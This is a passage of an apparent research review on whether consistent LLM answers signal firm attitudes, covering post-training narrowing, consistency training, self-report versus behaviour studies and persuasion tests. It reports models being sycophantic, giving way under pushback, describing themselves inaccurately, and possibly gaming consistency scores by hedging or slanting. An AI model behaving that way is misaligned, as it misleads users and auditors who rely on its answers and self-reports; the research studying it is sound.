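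How much this matters also depends on whether the evaluator compares wording or meaning. Two of the Feynman texts would match word for word less than 8% of the time, since the most common of the 80 texts appeared only 78 times. But the texts agreed about the birthplace, because Queens is part of New York City.

### How post-training narrows a model's outputs

Post-training can make a model's answers less varied, much as a low temperature does. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar, predictable text. They tested for this bias with 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt, matched on correctness ratings. Raters tended to judge a response more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. The weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where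 0 would mean no bias.

Zhang and colleagues then worked out what this bias does in training. Preference training typically maximises a reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The size of the penalty is set by a number, β. If the reward includes a bonus for typical text, the ideal result of training is

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × (a factor for real quality), with γ = 1 + α/β.

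When two answers are equally good, the quality factor cancels out, leaving the temperature formula with a temperature of 1/γ. For example, with α = 0.57 and an assumed β of 0.1, γ is 6.7, and a model that began with a 0.55 probability of yes ends with 0.79. Its repeat agreement rises from 0.51 to 0.67, although no rater preferred yes to no. Real training won't follow the formula exactly, but it could turn a slight lean in the pretraining text into a steady answer in this way.

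The narrowing appears even on subjects that have nothing to do with values. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, the models kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. The researchers then asked for several answers with a probability for each. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities came close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of pretraining text. In creative writing, the same kind of prompt recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Post-trained models therefore seem to retain many alternatives that they rarely produce when asked for a single answer.

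Training can also make a model repeat itself in fiction. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's tendency to write about a character named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. If that model named its lighthouse keeper Elias in fifty stories out of fifty, we would not conclude that it had a strong attitude to the name.

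Jang and colleagues measured the narrowing at each stage of post-training. They asked models to give answers in set proportions and scored the distance between the proportions requested and those produced, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). OLMo-2, an open model whose developers published every stage, scored 0.24 after pretraining, 0.32 after training on example conversations, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Extra pretraining did not have this effect on Qwen2.5. A version with extra pretraining scored 0.17, close to the base model's 0.20, while the post-trained assistant scored 0.54.

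They also adjusted the amount of post-training directly. They took the difference between the base model's weights and the assistant's, then added different multiples of it to the base model. Qwen2.5 gave its top answer an average probability of 0.59 with none of the difference added, 0.85 with all of it, and 0.95 with 1.25 times the difference. These experiments used small models, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones.

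Researchers disagree about which stage of training narrows a model's answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study by Liu in which training on example responses preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. After preference training, for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, all the answers to a question had the same meaning. Jang and colleagues found narrowing at the earlier stage too, including in a Mistral model that, according to its public description, had no training on human preferences, so typicality bias is probably not the only cause.

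Preference training may also hide disagreement among annotators. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites work showing that this training implicitly combines their differing preferences. A model could consistently give the same answer about euthanasia even if the people who rated its responses were divided.

The evidence on longer, open-ended answers is less settled. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports strong similarity among responses, both within one model and across models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the original study compared responses to one prompt with responses to unrelated prompts, since answers to the same question will have more in common than answers to different ones. Some of the effect remained under a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether it is real.

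### Trivial choices as a control

An evaluator who finds that a model is consistent about euthanasia also needs to know how consistent it is about things that don't matter. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make random choices, repeating each request 200 times at a temperature of 1.

| Request | Favourite answer | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|
| A number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% |
| A coin flip | Heads | 85% |
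| A number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% |
| A letter of the alphabet | G | 47% |

Other models differed widely. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time, Llama 3.3 70B answered 53 in 89% of calls, and GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, in only 11%. If Claude and GPT-5.4 both answered the euthanasia question the same way in 98% of runs, the result would be more informative for GPT-5.4, because Claude is just as consistent when the choice is arbitrary. Evaluators therefore need to run the control on each model they test.

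The trivial choices should match the value questions in format, number of options and temperature. The number of options matters because two runs agree by chance half the time with two equally likely answers, and a tenth of the time with ten. For a yes/no question about euthanasia, a fair comparison would be a choice between two colours, such as blue and green. The evaluator should average over many such choices, since pretraining text might favour blue.

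A researcher can remove the effect of temperature by comparing log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. If the model says yes to euthanasia with a probability of 0.99 and picks blue with a probability of 0.9, the log-odds are 4.6 and 2.2. Temperature divides both by the same number, so the first is always about 2.1 times the second.

If the two figures are about equal, general narrowing could account for all of the model's consistency about euthanasia, though its attitude could still be strong. If the value question has much higher log-odds, the formula from Zhang and colleagues suggests that either the base model already leaned further on euthanasia than on colours, or raters preferred one of the answers about euthanasia. Both explanations would be specific to the subject, unlike general narrowing.

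Two results from Jang and colleagues come close to this control, though they weren't designed as one. When asked for a random number from 1 to 5, GPT-4o gave the same number in 94% of calls. Jang and colleagues also had it answer opinion questions on five-point scales as one of several fictional people, described by features such as age, race and party. They made 50 calls for each of 100 combinations of person and question. GPT-4o gave the same answer in over 95% of calls for 75 of the combinations, including 57 where its answer never varied. The opinions were usually steadier than the random number, but not by much.

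The opinions also belonged to invented people. GPT-4o answered for them about as consistently as an evaluator might hope it would answer for itself, so repeating the question can't show her whether the model is expressing a lasting evaluation or playing a part. She could ask the euthanasia question again after assigning the model a persona that would answer no. If the model then answers no as consistently as it originally answered yes, consistency is a poor guide to how firmly it holds either answer.

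### Training that rewards consistency

Developers can also train models to be consistent. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-14B, an open model, in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They use "consistency" to mean that a model treats matching subjects from the political left and right alike. Their 50 pairs include Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and gun control and Second Amendment rights. This differs from giving the same answer when someone repeats or rewords a question.

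The researchers use two scores. For Sentiment Consistency, a separate judge model compares the two responses in a pair for differences in framing, such as caveats that appear on only one side. For Helpfulness Consistency, the judge rates each response separately and the researchers average the ratings. Despite its name, this second score measures the model's overall helpfulness. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would presumably get the same average as one that partly helped both.

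The training used about 500 prompts for each goal and rewarded them differently:

- On sentiment prompts, the judge placed each response on a five-point scale between a left-leaning example and a right-leaning one. The reward was highest at the midpoint. The researchers multiplied it by a second reward for helpfulness, so that a bland, evasive response would earn little.
- On helpfulness prompts, the reward rose with how directly and thoughtfully the model carried out the request, and refusals and heavy hedging scored lowest.

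Phan and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge during training and GPT-5.5 for the final evaluation, so that the model could not do well just by suiting one judge's quirks.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment Consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness Consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness | 82% | 98% |
| Refusals | 4% | 0% |

The last two rows come from Anthropic's paired-prompt test of even-handedness, which the researchers did not train on. A model scores well if it treats both requests in a pair alike, whether it helps with both or declines both. It could score 98% by writing one user a good case for gun control and the next user a good case against it. The improvement therefore isn't evidence either way about whether the model has a strong attitude to gun control. At most, it is evidence that the model handles political requests in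 a settled way.

### What a trained score is worth as evidence

Training models directly to raise a consistency score can make the score useless as evidence of a firm view. Suppose 90% of models with a firm view on euthanasia score above some threshold, as do 30% of other models. If an evaluator initially thinks a model is equally likely to be in either group, a high score raises the probability that its view is firm from 50% to 75%. But if developers train all the models to pass the threshold, and 98% of each group does, a high score leaves the probability at 50%.

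Phan and colleagues describe two ways a model could learn to score well on one of their metrics without becoming fair. It could hedge about everything, which looks balanced but isn't helpful, or argue enthusiastically for whatever the user asks, which looks helpful but slants each response. To prevent this, they reward balance and helpfulness together. The scores also change with the prompt. When they added Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness to prompts for Claude Opus 4.7, its Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

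When developers train a model to improve a score, the score regains some value as evidence if behaviour they did not reward also changes. Phan and colleagues have some evidence of such changes. The model improved on Anthropic's test, although that test resembles their own helpfulness measure. In a less similar test, the model chose between outcomes for different groups of people, and they calculated how much it valued a life in each group relative to a reference group. After training, the distance from equal value fell by between a quarter and two-thirds in the four categories they tested, which included race and religion. The model's preferences between policy proposals also became somewhat more centrist.

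The result about lives is encouraging, since the training didn't include comparisons between lives. But it uses the method of Mazeika and others, whose GPT-4o ranking of nationalities disappeared when Khan and colleagues added a neutral option. All of these tests also rely on responses to single prompts. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the tests therefore don't show whether the trained model stays even-handed through a long conversation with a partisan user.

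### Could sharp probabilities be the commitment?

A defender of consistency metrics might reply that extreme probabilities are how a model holds a commitment. An answer isn't weak just because it came from training, as the nurse who learned the rule about consent to pass an exam may still hold it firmly. And if a model has commitments, they can show only in the probabilities of what it writes.

Extreme probabilities may make an answer harder to change, because a counter-argument in the prompt has to shift the odds enough to put the other answer ahead. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55, the counter-argument only has to lower the odds slightly, but at 0.999 it has to lower them by a factor of about a thousand. The Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva is consistent with this, since verdicts that varied less between runs also changed less often when the researchers edited the post.

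However, the probabilities under one prompt do not show how far another prompt will shift them. In the test with A and B, Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o favoured A by more than 600 to 1 when they gave no instruction about proportions. When they asked for B 70% of the time, it chose B in all 200 calls. Telling it not to pick 42 stopped it from doing so, and it picked 37 in about half of the calls instead. Following an instruction is different from changing an answer in response to an argument, but these near-certain answers did not persist when the prompt changed.

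To support the defender's reading, an evaluator would need to show that sharper answers hold up better under counter-arguments, and that this effect is larger for euthanasia than for the choice between blue and green. She would also need to find the same view of euthanasia in the model's other work, such as the guidance on end-of-life care it drafts for the hospital. She could add post-training to one model in fractions and measure its repeat agreement, its resistance to argument and the content of its draft guidance at each strength. Post-training also changes how well a model follows instructions, so she would have to make the same measurements for trivial choices such as the colours. If all three measures rose together for euthanasia but only repeat agreement rose for the colours, the sharpening would look like part of what makes the attitude strong.

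## Do consistent self-reports predict what a model does?

To find out whether a model's consistent answers guide its behaviour, an evaluator has to observe the behaviour separately. Researchers have mostly done this with self-reports, which are statements a person or model makes about their own views or tendencies. For example, if a model says in every run that it is cautious, the evaluator can ask human readers how cautious its replies seem.

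Earlier studies mostly found a poor match between self-reports and behaviour, but they used personality questionnaires written for people. The mismatch could mean that models' self-reports are uninformative, or that traits such as extraversion describe models poorly. To tell these explanations apart, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) uses 300 new items about things that assistants visibly do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. One item is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". Models are also less likely to have memorised new items.

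### How steadily models describe themselves

Contreras gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers, at a temperature of 1 and in a new conversation each time. In 240 of the items, the model rated its agreement with a statement on a five-point scale. The other 60 described a situation and asked the model to choose one of four responses. A factor analysis of the 240 statements kept 100 of them and sorted them into five scales:

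- responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and showing enthusiasm;
- deference, which covers sticking to instructions and withholding judgement;
- guardedness, which covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests;
- boldness, which covers originality, confidence and having opinions;
- verbosity, which covers disclaimers, preambles and offers to continue.

The scales passed the usual tests of reliability. Cronbach's alpha, which is high when the items in a scale rank the models similarly, was at least 0.930 for each scale. Contreras also compared the models' scores from the first 15 runs with those from the last 15, and the correlation was at least 0.965 on every scale.

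That second figure describes averages over at least 150 answers, so it can be very high even if a model's single answers are quite unsteady. Suppose single answers typically vary by 0.8 points from run to run. The average of 15 runs of a 20-item scale would then vary by less than 0.05 points. The models differed from one another by much more than that (the standard deviations were 0.32 to 0.66 points), so the two halves would have a correlation of about 0.98. Some models were also steady from one answer to the next. The average deference scores ran from 1.01 to 1.98 on the five-point scale, so the model at 1.01 must have given the least deferential answer almost every time.

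Self-reports were inconsistent across formats. Contreras compared the models' rankings on the agree/disagree statements with their rankings on the multiple-choice situations about the same tendencies, and the average correlation was −0.07. An evaluator could therefore call these self-reports highly consistent or not consistent at all, depending on which kind of consistency she measured.

### What human readers saw

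To observe behaviour, Contreras gave each model 20 casual requests, four for each scale, and repeated each request five times, which produced 2,500 replies. One request asked for restaurant recommendations, which left room for an opinionated reply. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on all five tendencies, and three language models rated all 2,500.

Across the five scales, models' self-reports had an average correlation of 0.09 with the human ratings (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18).

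| Scale | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and model judges | Reliability of the human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

Noise in the ratings limits how high the correlations in the first column could be, but not enough to explain why most of them are so low. Even a perfect self-report would have correlated with the ratings at only 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the scale, and four of the five correlations are far below that. The human raters and the model judges also agreed fairly well, so the ratings pick up real differences between models.

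The mismatch on guardedness is the most informative, because readers agreed most about which models were guarded. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Contreras suggests that post-training may teach models to describe themselves as careful regardless of how cautious they are, but that doesn't obviously fit Opus.

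The guardedness result is not quite settled, though. On the four requests meant to bring out caution, the correlation was 0.35 instead of −0.14, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.62. Each model had only six to nine ratings on those requests, so the figure could be chance, but models may also show caution only when a request calls for it. In an earlier version of the analysis, the correlation over all the requests was positive, but it disappeared when Contreras corrected a scoring error that had counted some items in the wrong direction.

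Verbosity was the exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is 71% of the highest value the noisy ratings allow, although the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. When Contreras analysed each request separately, verbosity was the only scale on which self-reports and ratings were reliably correlated. Models that called themselves verbose did not write noticeably more words (0.12), but they tended to offer more additional help (0.35). Their self-reports seem to reflect how much they add unasked more than how long their replies are.

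For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings, so an evaluator who relied on model judges would have reached a more favourable conclusion. The difference between the correlations was statistically significant (*p* = .042), but this was a single test, uncorrected for the other scales. Perhaps models learn similar ideas of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which shape both their self-reports and their ratings of other models.

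The study has only 25 models, and several come from the same developer. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The items also concern general tendencies, not attitudes to issues, so a model that wrongly describes how cautious it is might still draft guidance that matches its answers about euthanasia.

### Asking about a specific act

Personality traits predict specific behaviours poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed about 0.20, as Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They therefore compared the Big Five traits, the usual framework for human personality, with questions from the Theory of Planned Behavior. In this theory, a person's intention to do something depends on her attitude to doing it, the social pressure she feels and how much control she thinks she has. In people,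 intention correlates with behaviour at about 0.47.

The questions named the act that the researchers were going to observe, as in "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". Eleven models answered them and did four tasks:

- in the risk task, the model decided how many cards to turn over in a game with rewards and penalties;
- in the sycophancy task, it answered a moral dilemma, saw someone else's conflicting opinion and answered again;
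- in the honesty task, it answered factual questions and rated its confidence twice;
- in the implicit bias task, it did a text version of a test that looks for stereotyped associations.

For each task, the questions covered two policies, such as playing cautiously and playing for large gains. The researchers tested each model with both policies under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt (standing instructions to the model), which gave about 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour per model for each task. They asked whether self-report and behaviour varied together within a model. Contreras instead asked whether models that describe themselves as more guarded than other models also behave that way.

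When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation was 0.40 on the risk, sycophancy and honesty tasks, which is within the human range. No Big Five trait had a correlation above 0.07 on any of the three. Individual models' overall correlations ranged from −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The honesty result comes closest to testing attitudes in the sense of evaluations, because the self-report that best predicted what the model then did was its attitude toward handling its confidence in a given way. The correlation was 0.67.

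Implicit bias went the other way, with a correlation of −0.59 between intention and behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who try hard to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it. A simpler explanation may be that behaviour was scored by how well it fitted the policy in question, either sorting words without bias or sorting them quickly and intuitively. A model that always endorses the unbiased policy more, but always sorts words in a stereotyped way, will get a strongly negative correlation even if its intentions and behaviour never change. When the researchers instead compared the difference in intention between the two policies with the difference in behaviour, the correlation was weakly positive (0.16). The −0.59 probably reflects models endorsing unbiased sorting while sorting in a stereotyped way, and is weaker evidence that good intentions make bias worse.

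The same check raised the correlation for risk-taking from 0.22 to 0.46 but lowered the correlation for sycophancy from 0.47 to −0.02. The check did not suit the honesty task because that task's two policies are not opposites.

### Priming or a common cause?

Self-reports and behaviour could match in a shared conversation for two reasons. Suppose the evaluator asks a model whether it supports a patient's right to die, gets a yes, and then asks it in the same conversation to write the hospital's guidance. The earlier answer may prime the model to support that right in the draft, because the answer is still in the text that the model is continuing. Or the answer and the draft may have a common cause, a tendency that the model acquired in training. Only a common cause would let the evaluator predict the guidance that the model writes for a hospital that has never asked for its opinion.

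Putting the two requests in separate conversations removes this kind of priming, and Kocielnik and colleagues did this with all four tasks. The table also shows how closely a model's self-reports in one arrangement matched its self-reports in the other, and does the same for its behaviour. All the figures are correlations.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Steadiness of self-reports | Steadiness of behaviour |
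|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Self-reports were still linked to behaviour for honesty, but not for sycophancy. In the sycophancy task, the models' self-reports stayed fairly steady while their behaviour changed. Several models almost never gave way to the conflicting opinion when questions about independent judgement were still in the conversation, but gave way 75% to 100% of the time in a new one. A safety auditor who asked a model about sycophancy and then tested it in the same conversation could have passed a model that usually gives way in a new conversation.

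The honesty result is good evidence that some self-reports can predict behaviour without priming, but it depends on a few models. In separate conversations, three models had correlations of 0.86, 0.95 and 0.97, while seven others had correlations of 0.15 or less. Across all tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation.

A common cause could also be the shared setup rather than a lasting tendency of the model. Each pair of separate conversations had the same system prompt, temperature and seed. If one version of the system prompt made a model both report being careful with its confidence and act that way, its self-reports and behavior would correlate even if it behaved differently under other instructions.

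### Personas steady the words more than the deeds

Kocielnik and colleagues then had each model play characters based on 30 descriptions of fictional people, on the theory that a definite identity might make self-reports and behaviour match more closely. With these personas, self-reports became steadier between conversations in 75% of model-task combinations, and the correlation measuring their steadiness rose by 0.14 on average.

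The self-reports did not become better predictors of behaviour. In separate conversations, the link between self-reports and sycophancy rose only from −0.07 to 0.09, and the link for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. No model that lacked an overall link gained one. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) found something similar with other tasks in *ActTraitBench*. Most of the 14 models they tested reflected an assigned personality more consistently in their self-reports than in their decisions.

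Yang and colleagues brought self-reports and behavior closer together by having the model state its personality traits, say which ones the situation involved and plan a consistent response before it decided. This reduced the mismatch in 12 of the 13 models for which they had both results. But it puts a self-report in front of the model when it decides, so it may work by the same kind of priming as a shared conversation. It would not help an evaluator predict what the model does without that prompt.

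### How to measure a mismatch

Yang and colleagues measured how far apart self-reports and behaviour are, whereas a correlation shows whether they vary together. They designed 11 everyday scenarios in which the respondent chooses a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to give someone, and then explains the choice. They revised the scenarios until people's choices correlated with their answers to a personality questionnaire. The final correlations, in groups of 47 or 94 people, ranged from 0.21 to 0.54. Yang and colleagues acknowledge assuming that a scenario that brings out trust or anxiety in people does the same in a model.

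GPT-5.4 scored each choice and explanation from 1 to 5, and the researchers adjusted the scores to fit the human distribution. Their measure, the Knowledge–Decision Gap, is the average squared difference between self-report and decision across the five traits. People had a gap of 0.445, or a typical difference of about 0.67 points.

| Model | Gap | Typical difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.189 | 0.43 |
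| Qwen3 8B | 0.234 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.849 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning version) | 1.541 | 1.24 |

The smallest model scored close to the middle of the scale on both self-report and behavior, so its two scores could hardly be far apart. The gap between them was smaller than the gap in people, but this is weak evidence that the model's self-reports predict its behavior better. An undecided model does well on Moore and colleagues' consistency score for a similar reason. The gap grows with model size, but this is also hard to interpret because the larger models may differ in training and in how they reason.

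Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, studied values in advice, which is closer to the hospital's guidance. They collected 4,941 dilemmas on which someone wants advice. For each one, a model stated whether the advice should encourage, discourage or be neutral toward each of ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. The model then wrote the advice, either immediately or after reasoning in four steps. Two other models identified which values the advice encouraged or discouraged.

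The researchers used a score called macro-F1 to compare the stated values with those in the advice. It measures agreement separately for each of the three labels and averages the results, so that one common label can't dominate the score. A perfect match scores 1. The table shows the results for 500 of the situations.

| Model | Advice written immediately | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
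|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

All four models gave advice that matched their stated values better than chance, but none came close to a full match. Reasoning before giving advice made the match slightly worse for three of them. Rakshit and colleagues found that GPT-4o often discussed values such as power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its advice.

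The score treats a value that the advice never mentions as neutral, though an omission does not necessarily mean that the model's position has changed. A model whose self-reports favour encouraging six values, but which writes a short reply about the two most relevant, will therefore seem to contradict itself on the other four. The labels that models assigned to the advice also matched human annotators' labels only moderately well (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.62).

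This study also found that GPT-4o mini's stated values were 92% consistent across different versions of the prompt. This score and the match scores below 0.5 don't prove that consistent stated values fail to guide advice, because GPT-4o mini was not one of the four models in the table. The study used the 92% only to justify choosing a single prompt for the rest of the study.

### When behaviour does carry over

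The best evidence that models have stable tendencies comes from comparing their behaviour across tasks. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people three tasks with almost nothing in common: flying a drone through wind and obstacles, deciding how urgently a patient needed care, and dividing money between safe and volatile investments.

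In each task, the model rated the danger of the situation from 0 to 100 and made a choice, which the researchers placed in one of five categories from most cautious to most aggressive. They fitted a curve showing how the expected choice changed with the rated danger, and used the area under it to measure risk attitude. This distinguishes a model that takes risks because it rates the danger as low from one that rates it as high and takes the risk anyway.

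They also measured consistency by repeating the same situations 30 times. The first column below shows how much a model's danger ratings varied, relative to their average. The second shows how often the model made its most common choice when its danger ratings were similar. Both are averages over the three tasks.

| Model | Variation in danger ratings | Most common choice | Same order in all three tasks? |
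|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2% | 99.7% | Yes |
| Qwen3-Max | 20.2% | 96.3% | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.0% | 95.3% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0% | 88.0% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 87.7% | Yes |
| Grok 4 | 16.1% | 80.3% | No |

Five of the six models came in the same order, from most cautious to most aggressive, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive with the drone but the most cautious with patients and money. Sun and colleagues left Grok out after seeing the results, which usually weakens a finding but has little effect here. If the order in each task were random, five particular models would have a 1 in 14,400 chance of keeping the same order in all three. The chance that any five of the six would do so is at most 1 in 2,400.

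This result supports the view that models have lasting dispositions. A hospital that knew how a model handled investments could have predicted whether it would be more or less cautious with patients than four of the other models. However, the study compares behaviour with other behaviour. The models rated how dangerous each situation was, but no one asked them whether they were cautious. They may have stable risk attitudes that they would describe wrongly if asked, as seems to happen with guardedness.

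### Predicting behaviour is different from marking strength

If consistency measures attitude strength, self-reports should predict behaviour better where they are more consistent, because stronger attitudes guide behaviour more. Statisticians call this moderation, meaning that the link between self-report and behaviour depends on the level of consistency. Contreras's self-reports were steady but predicted almost nothing (0.09). That result alone does not show that consistency fails to measure attitude strength, because it does not compare more consistent self-reports with less consistent ones.

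Suppose a model's stated positions on 100 issues have an overall correlation of about 0.2 with the advice it writes. If the correlation is 0.4 on the 50 issues where its answers are steadiest and zero on the rest, consistency is a useful sign of strength, even though self-reports predict the advice poorly overall. If the correlation is instead 0.6 on both halves, self-reports predict the advice much better, but their consistency doesn't help us tell which ones to trust.

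Research on people changed its question in the same way after Wicker, and later studies show that the link between attitudes and behavior can be weak overall but stronger for stable attitudes.

A weak overall link between self-reports and behavior does count against consistency if almost all the self-reports in a study are highly consistent, because the consistent ones must then be predicting poorly. Almost all the self-reports in Contreras's study may be highly consistent, but the correlation of 0.965 can't show whether they are, since it describes averages rather than single answers.

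None of these five studies set out to test moderation, but some of their results bear on it. The persona experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. Personas made self-reports steadier, but the self-reports did not predict behaviour any better. That counts against consistency as a sign of attitude strength, although steadiness that comes from playing a character may differ from that of a model answering for itself. Results across the study's four tasks show no clear pattern. Self-reports about honesty were the steadiest and predicted behaviour best, but those about sycophancy were the next steadiest and did not predict behaviour.

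In the risk study, Grok 4 was the only model whose risk attitude did not carry over between tasks, and its choices also varied most within a task. This hints that consistency predicts whether an attitude carries over, but with six models there is a one-in-six chance that the exception would be the least consistent by chance alone. Qwen3-Max had the most variable danger ratings, yet it kept its rank among the models.

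Testing whether consistency moderates the link between self-reports and behaviour requires a comparison across models or across issues. Kocielnik and colleagues' method won't work for very consistent self-reports, because a model that gives the same self-report under all 54 settings has no variation to compare with its behaviour. Contreras has published all the responses and ratings, so another researcher could calculate how consistent each of the 25 models was and compare the more consistent half with the rest. But with 12 models in one group and 13 in the other, even the difference between a correlation of 0.7 in the more consistent group and zero in the other would fall just short of statistical significance. An evaluator could instead take one model and several hundred issues like euthanasia, and check whether the documents it drafts follow its answers more closely on the issues where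 those answers are most consistent.

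## Do consistent answers resist pressure to change?

A strong attitude survives attempts to change it. Asking a model whether euthanasia should be legal in fifty different wordings doesn't test this, because a good paraphrase adds nothing that bears on the answer. To test resistance, the evaluator has to apply pressure that could change the model's answer, which she can do in several ways.

| Pressure | Example | What it adds |
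|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Permit" in place of "allow" | No reason to change |
| Bare pushback | "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | The user's disagreement |
| Group opinion | Three other assistants answer no | Other people's or models' disagreement |
| Argument or evidence | A report that relatives put pressure on patients | A reason |
| Accumulated context | The model reads a long book by an opponent of euthanasia | Related text, with no request to change |
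| Further training | Developers train the model on new examples | A change to the model itself |

An answer that is stable under rewording can still change under other kinds of pressure. Suppose two models each answer yes with a probability of 0.99 (odds of 99 to 1) under every wording. If an objection divides the first model's odds by 10, its probability of yes falls only to 0.91. If the same objection divides the second model's odds by 1,000, its probability of yes falls to 0.09. Rewording a question therefore gives little information about how far an objection will move a model, although it gives a lot about the model's initial probability.

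Even tests of resistance can depend on wording. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) found only moderate agreement between rewordings of the same challenge on whether a model would hold its position. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) therefore uses five wordings for each of four kinds of pushback: simple doubt, an appeal to an expert, distress, and an appeal to other people's opinions. The content of a challenge can matter too. *Not One Belief* (2026) points out that most studies combine "you are wrong" with a specific alternative answer, so a model that switches may be reacting to either.

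### Six models under repeated persuasion

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried to talk six models out of correct answers. The models answered yes/no questions about general facts, medical research and whether a text was hate speech. GPT-4o wrote up to four messages per conversation in favour of the wrong answer, using repetition, logic, claims of credibility or emotional appeals.

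After each message, the researchers asked the yes/no question and read the answer from the model's token probabilities. They left this check out of the conversation so it could not affect later turns. They used it because a model can reject an argument in its reply and still change its answer. The robustness score is 100% minus the share of answers that had changed from right to wrong by the fourth message.

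| Model | General facts | Medical research | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 42.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9% | 28.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.7% | 17.2% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3% | 12.7% | 7.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9% | 4.7% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 4.7% |

Llama 3.3 was much more robust than Mistral on general facts, but much less robust on the hate speech questions, which come closest to asking for an evaluation. A single resistance score for each model would hide this reversal, just as a single consistency score can hide differences between issues.

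The results don't show whether a model's own consistent answers resist persuasion. Huang and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, which removed 14% of the factual questions and 44% of those about hate speech. All six models then received the same questions. Llama 3.2 may have been unsure of many answers that GPT-4o was sure of, and if so, its low scores partly reflect that initial uncertainty. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same developer, may have shared more of GPT-4o's confidence.

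### Confidence predicts resistance, but asking for it can reduce it

Huang and colleagues also repeated the experiment while asking each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 5 with every answer. Models gave in sooner on answers they had initially rated with lower confidence. Confidence usually fell for several turns before an answer changed, but stayed high when the answer never changed. This resembles the pattern in people, who tend to resist change more when they are more certain, and it suggests that a model's stated confidence gives some information about how firm an answer is.

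However, asking for the ratings made models less robust overall. Average robustness fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. Qwen 2.5 7B's score on hate speech fell from 61.1% without the ratings to 4.9% with them. The two least robust models mostly improved, and Mistral's score on general facts rose from 8.9% to 45.2%.

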